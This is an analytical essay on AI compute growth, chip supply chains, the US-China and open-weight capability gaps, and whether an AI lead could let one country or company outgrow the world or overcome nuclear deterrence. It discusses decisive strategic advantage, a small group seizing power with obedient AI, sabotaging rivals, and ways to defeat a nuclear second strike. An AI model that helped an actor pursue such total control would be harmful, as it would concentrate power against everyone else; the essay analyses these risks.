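The world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, more than 60 per cent of the compute in use at any time is less than a year old. A company with a quarter of the total that stopped buying would hold less than a tenth after a year. A buyer that obtained a whole year's output would own most of the world's compute.

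The compute added each quarter rose about sixfold over 2023. Since 2024 it has risen about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But the amounts are now huge. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, about as much computing power as all of China had at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's growth shows that a smaller company can gain on a larger one. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year and should reach about $50 billion in 2026. If both trends continued, Anthropic would be spending more than OpenAI within about a year.

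In June, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, expected America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or roughly 2 per cent of US national income. It put the worldwide total at almost $1 trillion. The plans have grown since. Figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) imply about $740 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone. But the Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead fragile, because grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit building at home while China and the Gulf states are working to attract or build data centres.

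### What compute buys

Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents would let a developer carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time. Developers use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final training runs, so a developer with more chips tends to find better methods as well as train larger models.

Compute also limits how many AI workers an actor can run. Epoch's Jason Li estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million copies of a frontier model at once (summarised by Stewart, 2026, in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*). Since the copies need no sleep, they would supply as many working hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. If those chips were split between countries in the same proportions as those sold since 2022, the United States, which employs roughly 160 million people today, would have the equivalent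 of 100 to 520 million extra workers, and China 14 to 72 million.

Hours of work are a crude measure, because there are many jobs AI cannot yet do however long it runs. Such estimates also depend heavily on the method. By one method, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute was equivalent to about 7 million digital workers. Another method, which started from a guess at the human brain's computing speed, gave around 100,000.

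A chip can't serve customers and run experiments at the same time. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. It could have nearly doubled its research capacity by shutting down ChatGPT, but it would have lost the revenue that pays for more chips. A developer that believed it was months from superintelligence might accept that loss.

### The narrow points of the supply chain

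A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under increasing strain and tracks three of its inputs: advanced processors, memory and packaging.

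The United States has used these narrow points against China. Its export controls keep Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, from buying the best memory and manufacturing equipment. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. In 2028 Nvidia should have about 11 times as much usable memory and get about 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it would produce roughly 100 times as much compute as Huawei. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply that year, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

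Chip sales to China could undo much of the American advantage in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so the shipment would bring China from about 2 million H100-equivalents to 5 million. Anthropic argues that the main American task is to avoid squandering the advantage, but it competes with Chinese developers, so it has an obvious interest in tight export controls.

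Smuggling and renting chips also weaken the controls. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, says $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive told Congress the company had broken no trade laws. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, because customers can use chips over the internet without importing them.

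China has some leverage. It controls about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from there, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). But China would suffer more than the United States from a general breakdown in the chip trade. For every $1,000 that buyers in China spend on finished goods and services, $15.20 goes to chipmakers, compared with $5.70 in the United States. Stewart reports Epoch's conclusion that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a supply shock. That figure covers chips of every kind, including those in cars and washing machines, so it is a better measure of the risk to China's economy than of the risk to its AI projects.

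Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could therefore restrain an American leader in AI by withholding new chips or the means to make them. This would work well over several years but hardly at all over a few months, because the leader could keep using the chips it already had. So suppliers have much less power over an intelligence explosion that needs no new hardware than over one that does. If a war stopped production in Taiwan, nobody would get new chips, and shares of computing power would freeze with the United States far ahead.

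The owner of a data centre can act faster. A cloud company that rented chips to a runaway project could switch them off the same day, if it noticed in time and wanted to. This could happen to OpenAI and Anthropic, but not to Google, which owns its chips.

### What keeps a leader ahead

AI companies use the money they make from selling AI to buy more chips, which help them build better AI to sell. In October, Stewart put annual revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. The six leading Chinese AI companies earned about $11 billion between them. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, customers keep paying the leaders even though free models are improving because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Interconnects says this leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

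Money and chips also attract researchers. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang observes that many Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher salaries, talented colleagues, and more compute. A leader can also buy chips ahead of its rivals through long contracts with TSMC and the memory makers, which would leave less for everyone else. Because most of the world's chips were made recently, a company that won most new production for two years would have most of the world's compute.

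The remaining advantages, secrecy and the use of AI for research, reinforce each other. A developer can use its best model to help develop the next one months before anyone else has access to that model. If the company keeps the methods it discovers this way secret, followers have to discover them independently. Segal thinks middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union will never catch up if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves but still need huge amounts of energy, compute and capital.

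### How followers catch up

Seeing that something works helps a follower, who no longer risks spending a fortune on a dead end. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published both its parameters and an account of the method.

A follower can also train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In early 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. Distillation is much cheaper than working out how to produce good answers in the first place, but the follower needs access to the leader's model, and the resulting model is rarely better than the leader's. Developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning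 and closing suspicious accounts.

Employees take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now earns more than OpenAI. Some employees also take files, and in 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

The last route is open-weight release, where a developer publishes its model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Every state and company gets access at once, and the developer can't take the model back. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to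 users. A model well behind the frontier can evidently do serious damage, so the spread of models can make rivals dangerous to a leader before they catch up.

Chinese developers have a seventh of the compute but are only months behind, mostly because compute and algorithms are improving so fast. Suppose that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse reported. Each side's effective compute then grows nearly eightfold a year, and a follower with one-seventh of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms would reach the leader's present position in about 11 months. Wang puts the actual American lead at six to nine months. Distillation, sharper focus or benchmarks that overstate the Chinese models' abilities could explain the difference.

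If effective compute doubled each year, the same follower would be almost three years behind. Faster growth shortens the delay in this calculation because the ratio of the follower's compute to the leader's stays fixed and both use the same algorithms. If the delay in months stays fixed instead, faster growth widens the gap in capability. Which of these happens depends on whether followers keep getting the leader's new methods, and they may not if AI makes the discoveries inside one company and no one publishes them.

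### The measured gaps

AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka used an index from the company Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the same index and finds that the lag reached 9.8 months around December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months.

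Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open-weight models behind the frontier at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months in October 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

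Benchmarks that anyone can download may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. The difference may arise because developers train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or concentrate on the skills that famous tests measure. The private tests are probably the better guide to how well models handle unfamiliar work, and they suggest that a three-month estimate of the lag is too low.

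In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would likely match American ones that year, while the United States would keep its advantage in compute. Wang estimates that Chinese models still haven't caught up, but the prediction about compute has been more accurate.

The gaps between the leading American companies are smaller. On Epoch's capabilities index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 169. Earlier in the year, a four-month lag for open-weight models corresponded to 8 points, so a 5-point gap would be about two and a half months. The index barely separates some pairs of models. It gives only a 72 per cent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

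### Models the public cannot use

All these figures compare released models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. If a company uses a model for four months before releasing it, an open-weight developer three months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the unreleased one. Open-weight developers may have unreleased models too, but a company that competes by giving its models away has less reason to delay releasing them.

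Axios relied on insiders and did not say how large the difference is. Some public evidence suggests that Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models are close to each other, at least in mathematics. On November 23, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). This algebraic counterpart of the famous P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s, and each company presumably used some of its strongest AI to solve it.

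The close timing of the two proofs could mislead, because Anthropic may have had its proof for weeks, or OpenAI may have had one ready and released it only because Anthropic had moved first. The proofs also cover only one problem, in a field where a computer can check every step and AI is unusually strong. Still, the timing would be surprising if one company were a year ahead of the other. It doesn't show how far behind Google, Meta or the Chinese developers are.

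According to Axios, staff at the two companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would hide the gap and slow diffusion, because a rival can't distil a model it can't query and would have to rely on hiring, theft or its own research. The company would give up revenue from its best model but could keep selling older ones. Proposals to make companies sell access to their internal models are partly a response to the risk that companies will withhold them.

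### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could leave everyone else behind.

Hanson bases his case on how innovation usually happens. Growth comes from many small improvements by many firms in many places. Firms copy one another, trade, and buy tools and parts from specialists, so a firm that finds a better method soon makes others more productive too. Farming and industry each made the whole economy grow much faster, but neither let one village or factory outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and saw no reason for one team to discover most of it. A project that cut itself off would miss everyone else's discoveries.

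Yudkowsky replied that intelligence differs from other products because it produces the innovations. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains, and evolution had little time to make them different, yet humans went to the Moon. He inferred that a few changes to a mind's design can greatly increase what it can do. An AI that improved its own design would also get better at finding the next improvement, so the gains would compound inside one machine without passing through the market. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, which does almost nothing until each fission triggers slightly more than one other. He also doubted that AI projects could share much, since knowledge from one AI might be useless to another with a different design.

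Hanson's predictions about how the technology would spread have held up better than Yudkowsky's. Several companies are at or near the frontier, and none of the insights that transformed the field gave its discoverer a lasting lead. Most of the information in the models came from text that millions of people wrote. Distillation transfers knowledge between systems of different design, which Yudkowsky had thought would be difficult. Frontier AI has also needed suppliers in a dozen countries and hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips, while Yudkowsky had thought it possible that a small team could build advanced AI with a few deep insights.

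Yudkowsky looks more right about the nature of AI. Hanson expected capability to build up through many specialised tools, but simple general methods applied on a huge scale beat most of them. An early sign was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without human examples. Within three days it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his view, while Hanson answered that progress in one narrow game showed little about the economy. Hanson's answer is much less convincing now that single models have learned to write code, prove theorems and translate languages.

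Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what happens once AI does the research, which it has barely begun to do. On public benchmarks, open-weight models have stayed three or four months behind for about a year, even though METR thinks Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. If METR is right, the followers must have sped up too. Hanson would expect this, and it counts against the view that AI-driven research already favours the leader. But an intelligence explosion of the kind Yudkowsky described would start inside one company, and outsiders might not be able to test the first models that showed it.

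## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country that got far ahead in AI would still have to turn its lead into power over everyone else, and it could do this through economic growth instead of war. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the leader could grow until it produced more than 99 per cent of the world's output, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He suggests that growth might speed up as an economy gets bigger, so that the biggest economy outgrows the rest, or that the leader might take resources in space that nobody owns yet. Davidson's conclusions are tentative, and he doesn't consider what other countries' armed forces might do.

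### A model of two economies

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, which keeps their shares of world output constant. Davidson thinks AGI and robots would change this, because a country could then manufacture workers. It could use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output, so its growth rate would keep rising. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

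Suppose two economies, of size 2 and size 1, do not trade or share technology, and each follows the equation used earlier for AI capability, dY/dt = Y², where Y is now output. Each economy's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size, and an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − Y₀t) at time t.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
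| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

By time 0.495 the leader has 99 per cent of the total, even though it has taken nothing from the follower, which has nearly doubled in size.

If technology spreads, the follower makes up a fraction s of the gap between the two growth rates. It then grows as dF/dt = F × (F + s(L − F)), where L and F are the sizes of leader and follower, and the ratio L/F is 1 + (L/2)¹⁻ˢ. If s is a half, the follower has reached 12.4 when the leader reaches 100, so the leader has 89 per cent of the combined total. The leader still pulls away, but it reaches 99 per cent only at a size of about 19,000, compared with about 200 without any spread of technology. If s is 1, both grow at the same rate and the leader stays at two-thirds. The follower catches up only if s is above 1, so that copying makes it grow faster than the leader, as Japan and China both did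 for decades.

Pooling by the other economies hurts the leader more. If there are three followers of size 1 instead of a single follower, the leader starts with 40 per cent of the total. If the three stay apart, the leader has 94 per cent by time 0.49. If they combine into one economy of size 3 and shut the leader out, their economy reaches size 300 by time 0.33, while the leader's reaches 5.9.

A physical limit on growth lets the follower catch up, as the ceiling on AI capability did. If neither of the original two economies can grow beyond 100, the leader stops growing at time 0.49 and the follower catches up at time 0.99.

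### From a quarter of world output to more than half

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could pool their economies and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world on its own. A coalition of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia might already have enough, since by his figures they produce just over half.

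He draws on the Industrial Revolution to argue that a single country could outgrow the rest of the world. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent to 8 per cent. If AI multiplied American output by eight relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States just over 70 per cent of world output. The same factor would give China two-thirds.

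Britain's rise is weak evidence that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. It took four centuries, and Britain conquered an empire in that time. Britain tried to keep its technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843, but Samuel Slater memorized the design of its cotton-spinning machines and took it to America in 1789. The United States overtook Britain in total output well before 1900. Poorer countries fell further behind. Income per person in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. An industrial lead can evidently last for centuries over countries that lack the skills and capital to copy it. But Britain's strongest rivals caught up with it, and a country seeking total control has to outgrow rivals like these.

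*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, asks whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence, like the first, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest. It leaves the question open because it covers only what can be measured today and largely sets AGI aside. The estimates it collects of AI's boost to output range from about 1 to 45 per cent, mostly over ten years. Even if the United States gained the full 45 per cent and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise only from 25 to about 33 per cent.

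A country could outgrow the world only if AI could do every task that people do, a case those studies exclude. For that case, the economists cite Robin Hanson's estimate of 45 per cent growth a year, which would double output in less than two years. In April, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, raised the question of a second divergence again.

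A country with more than half of world output would still depend on others for parts it can't make. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and would recover in about 19 months if its output doubled every year. It could also use the threat of a break to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually, which Davidson finds especially plausible. But his example of a sudden break assumes that every country would lose the same proportion of its output, and a leader that lacked one essential machine could lose far more than the country that made it.

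### Keeping the technology at home

Davidson is least sure about diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it computed. He thinks even that graph made similar systems much easier to build. Anyone who buys a robot could also take it apart to learn how it is made.

The leader's own companies would also have strong reasons to spread its technology. They would have plenty of AI labour, but most of the world's factories, manual workers and raw materials are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI systems teach workers in Germany to build robots with the machines they already have. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the gains. Their robots would then build the next generation in Germany too.

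A government trying to outgrow the world would have to forbid many of these sales, which would hurt its own companies and reduce its current output. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that American voters and businesses would accept this, because it would make both them and friendly democracies poorer. Such an effort might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy. He thinks it more likely that an American-led coalition would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending current chip controls.

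A coalition may be hard to form and keep together. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25, and anyone who foresees this may refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a coalition together. A single country is less likely to split, because its government can stop a region or a group of companies from breaking away.

The American government both promotes and restricts technology exports. The Council of Economic Advisers describes a strategy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports", which would bring in revenue and make other countries dependent on American suppliers. It would also give American technology to the countries that Davidson's leader has to outgrow. But the government restricts chip sales to China, and this year it briefly put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after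 the model's release. It can evidently act fast, but blocking one model briefly is much easier than policing every sale of robots, designs and AI services for years.

### Whether a small country or a company could do it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued in 2019 that a lead of months could be worth decades at the old pace of progress, replied that Davidson was overrating diffusion because people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's economy were advancing a hundred times as fast as normal, foreign engineers would still need months or years to copy a product, and their copy would be obsolete by the time they finished. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would do the secret work, leaving hardly anyone to recruit. Kokotajlo concluded that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months,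 and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as much as inventing. He was assuming that foreigners would have good AI of their own or access to the leader's, while Kokotajlo was assuming they would have nothing comparable. Davidson then conceded that Germany might well fail to catch up using AI that was six months behind. He estimated that a six-month lead in a very fast intelligence explosion might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who were also much smarter and thought four times as fast. But he argued that improvements in software must level off eventually, and that if industry still had years of growth ahead by then, Germany would have equally good AI in time to share in that growth. Kokotajlo expected factories to multiply so quickly that it would already be too late.

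They also disagreed about who would benefit from factories abroad. Davidson pointed out that a robot plant in Germany counts towards German output even if Americans own it, and that the German government can tax it. Kokotajlo compared such plants to the mines, plantations and railways that Europeans built in their colonies. He accepted that taxes would bring in a lot of money if the leader allowed them, but he doubted that the money would buy much that mattered, because the leader would keep its best AI and machines for itself and sell the second best.

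Davidson thought some foreign companies could still have strong bargaining power. ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the profits from any new chip-making machines, and if the leader refused, it could wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or go straight to its suppliers. Davidson thought that getting around ASML would take many months, since much of what the company knows is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection. He conceded that if the leader could keep sabotaging its rivals, ASML would have no viable runner-up to deal with.

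Trade and taxes therefore spread the gains only as long as someone else can supply advanced AI. Several companies can today, and the closest are months apart. A government that merged the American projects would remove most of that competition, and sabotaging the Chinese ones would remove the rest.

The value of a head start also depends on how fast factories can multiply. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses official tables of what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017 to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if robots did all the work. He estimates that, with no new technology, output would double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years counting construction time. The first doubling would take several years because today's economy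 has so few robots.

If output doubles every year, a six-month head start multiplies it by only 1.4. If the United States grew at that rate for nine months while other countries didn't grow at all, its share of world output would rise from 25 to 36 per cent. It would need about 19 months to pass half. Kokotajlo's example of a small country was Israel, which has around half a per cent of world output. To pass half within six months, Israel would have to double its output every 24 days. He had first imagined Israel with 5 per cent of the world's compute, but withdrew this because the United States, with more than ten times as much, would soon catch up.

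Better technology could make growth faster than Binder's rate, which assumes the production methods of 2017. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. Kokotajlo puts the chance that superintelligent systems could build tiny self-copying machines in under three months at between 5 and 50 per cent. Progress in robotics so far gives little reason to expect such speed. According to *The industrial explosion*, robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, while AI algorithms take a year or less. Each round of robots building robots also takes longer than a round of AI improving AI. On this evidence, a six-month lead looks too short for a small country to outgrow the rest of the world, but two or three years might be enough for a large one.

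A company would have to grow even more. The world's factories, machines, buildings and other productive capital are worth about $400 trillion. Davidson supposes that an AI company acquires $1 trillion of this capital and then has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, as Davidson expects soon after AGI, it would end with about $1.7 trillion. He later found the faster rate more plausible, because the company's AI would keep improving before the nine months began, but he would still bet against the company succeeding.

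Kokotajlo thinks a company could outgrow the rest of the world by trading with it. The company would sell software, drugs and entertainment, use the money to buy materials and labour for a private robot economy, and keep the best machines for itself. A company can hold back its technology more easily than a country can, since a single management decides what to sell. But the company would need a government that let it build this economy without taxing it heavily or taking it over.

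### Resources in space

Growth on Earth has to stop eventually, and followers could then catch up, as they do in the model with a limit. In Davidson's second route, the leader prevents this by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect all of it might increase its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. Suppose the leader has 90 per cent of world output when its growth on Earth starts to level off. If it claims 90 per cent of the solar system's resources before the others can get there, they will have no way to catch up, even after they learn everything it knows.

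Here the leader takes only a share of space resources proportional to its share of output. That makes an existing lead permanent but doesn't create one. A country with 60 per cent of output could become dominant this way only if it took, say, more than 90 per cent of the resources. Davidson leaves open whether it could. Other countries might anticipate this and insist on their share.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the first actor to start building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, could take nearly everything. Machines would mine asteroids to make collectors, which would power more mining. Most of the growth would come at the end. In one published plan, 99 per cent of the material comes in the last four years of a 31-year project. The post estimates that four years after a project began with $500 million,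 a rival would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. The first mover could also build closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's collectors.

The result in this example depends mostly on the four-year head start. One critic of the post replied that countries with the necessary technology would all start growing as fast as they could, since waiting even a year would be ruinous. Another doubted that anyone could build the technology in secret, because most of it doesn't exist and developing it would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme. Davidson commented that there is probably so much room for growth on Earth that a leader could win a decisive strategic advantage without expanding into space. If he is right, expanding into space would matter mainly because it would stop the other countries from ever recovering.

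### What production does not settle

A country with most of the world's output would still need a way to make others obey. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a country with twice its rival's output could be 30 years ahead in technology, which would be enough for military dominance. Output used to take about 30 years to double, so the rival would need about that long to reach the leader's current size. But a larger economy is a sign of more advanced technology only if the extra output comes from better technology. The American economy is about six times the size of Japan's, largely because America has more people, and it isn't decades ahead. A robot economy could likewise be larger just because it had more copies of the same robot.

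Binder argues more directly that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones, and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A two-year head start would mean four times the production. A country with such an economy would probably win a long conventional war.

A larger economy has not given countries control over nuclear-armed states, though. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, and the United States can't dictate to either. When a critic raised this with Davidson, he agreed that he had overlooked it but said a large enough technological lead might eventually let a country destroy its rivals' ability to strike back. Until then, the rivals would see their share of world output shrink while they still had weapons that could destroy the leader's factories.

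## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear-armed rivals

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a country with a small economy can deter a much larger one. The threat works only if some of the weapons would survive a surprise attack. A state that could still retaliate after such an attack has what strategists call a secure second strike. States get it by keeping weapons at sea, moving them around on land or burying them, and the biggest nuclear powers combine several of these methods.

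In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares a clash between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, where size and strength mattered most. A clash between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government usually cares more about its own survival than its enemies care about removing it.

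An actor that led in AI and wanted total control would have to either take away its nuclear-armed rivals' ability to retaliate or gain control without provoking them into using it.

### Disarming a nuclear power

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that a state could defeat a rival's second strike in three ways: by destroying all of the rival's weapons at once, disabling the systems that carry the order to launch, or intercepting the missiles in flight.

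An attacker would need extraordinary reliability to destroy a rival's entire nuclear arsenal at once. Suppose the rival has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average three would survive, and the chance that none would is about 5 per cent. If the attacker's chance of destroying each weapon is 99.9 per cent, the chance that none survives rises to about 74 per cent, which still leaves about a one-in-four risk of nuclear retaliation. These figures assume that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. In practice, a single mistaken assumption could make the whole attack fail, and one surviving submarine could carry many warheads.

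AI would probably help most with finding mobile missiles on land. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed alongside Lalwani, says the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. He thinks submarines will be harder to find, and cites the researcher Tom Stefanick's estimate that they will remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. A state can also protect its forces with decoys and camouflage, which don't require AI as good as the attacker's. AI may even help with hiding. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a summary of work at the research organisation RAND, lists deception among the things the American military should use AI for.

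Winter-Levy thinks the hardest part is doing everything at the same time, with almost no warning and no margin for error. Fearon is more concerned that nobody can rehearse it. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and he doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds. Edward Geist of RAND argues that some of the tracking problems are too complex for any computer to solve, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

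An attack on command systems looks more plausible, because it could happen mostly through software. Winter-Levy considers this the most likely way for AI to make a difference, and also the hardest to assess. But an attacker can't test its methods on the real network without seeming to start a war, and success might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

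An attacker might also try to deceive the people who decide whether to launch. NTI (2025), a nuclear security nonprofit, raises the concern that human control over launch decisions may not be enough if AI makes the information behind them unreliable. Deception would be risky for the attacker, since a confused government might hesitate but might also launch by mistake.

Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. The other side can overwhelm it with more missiles and decoys, or deliver its weapons some other way. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

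Imperfect capabilities can still be effective in combination, though. If the strike destroys each weapon with 99 per cent probability and the defence stops 90 per cent of the survivors, each weapon has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. The chance that none gets through is then 74 per cent, the same as with the far more reliable strike.

Governments also differ in how much damage they would accept. Most academic strategists think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter anyone. American policymakers have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that the ability to limit damage makes threats more believable. A leader who took that view could try to dominate a rival even if unsure of destroying all its weapons.

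### The argument from cost

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming attack has always been possible but too expensive. Much of the cost of military hardware comes from engineering, testing and paperwork, which AI could do. Pimpale expects this to make the hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A state with an AI lead could then afford several enormous projects at once, including finding submarines and intercepting the missiles that survived the attack. More precise strikes might also reduce the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

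The argument depends on what each side must spend to cancel out the other's spending. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins. The side building interceptors would win if AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000. But Pimpale forecasts a tenfold cut, which would bring the price down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and cheap decoys could then give the advantage back to the side building missiles.

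The example also assumes that the rival's costs don't fall. A rival nine months behind in AI would get the same savings nine months later, while systems of this kind take years to build. Cheaper hardware also doesn't solve Fearon's problem, because the attacker still can't rehearse. Pimpale shows that a large and lasting lead could endanger deterrence, but doesn't show this for a short lead.

Both sides of this debate expect threatened states to respond by building more weapons and putting them on higher alert. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball writes that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals and deploy more weapons. Such responses may preserve deterrence, but they make accidents more likely, especially if governments give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch weapons for fear that an attack could cut off their leaders.

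### Getting its way without a war

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries, for example by threatening to shut down their power grids and banks, but nuclear deterrence would stay in place. Only a "strategic monopoly", which would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the state's mercy, would amount to total control.

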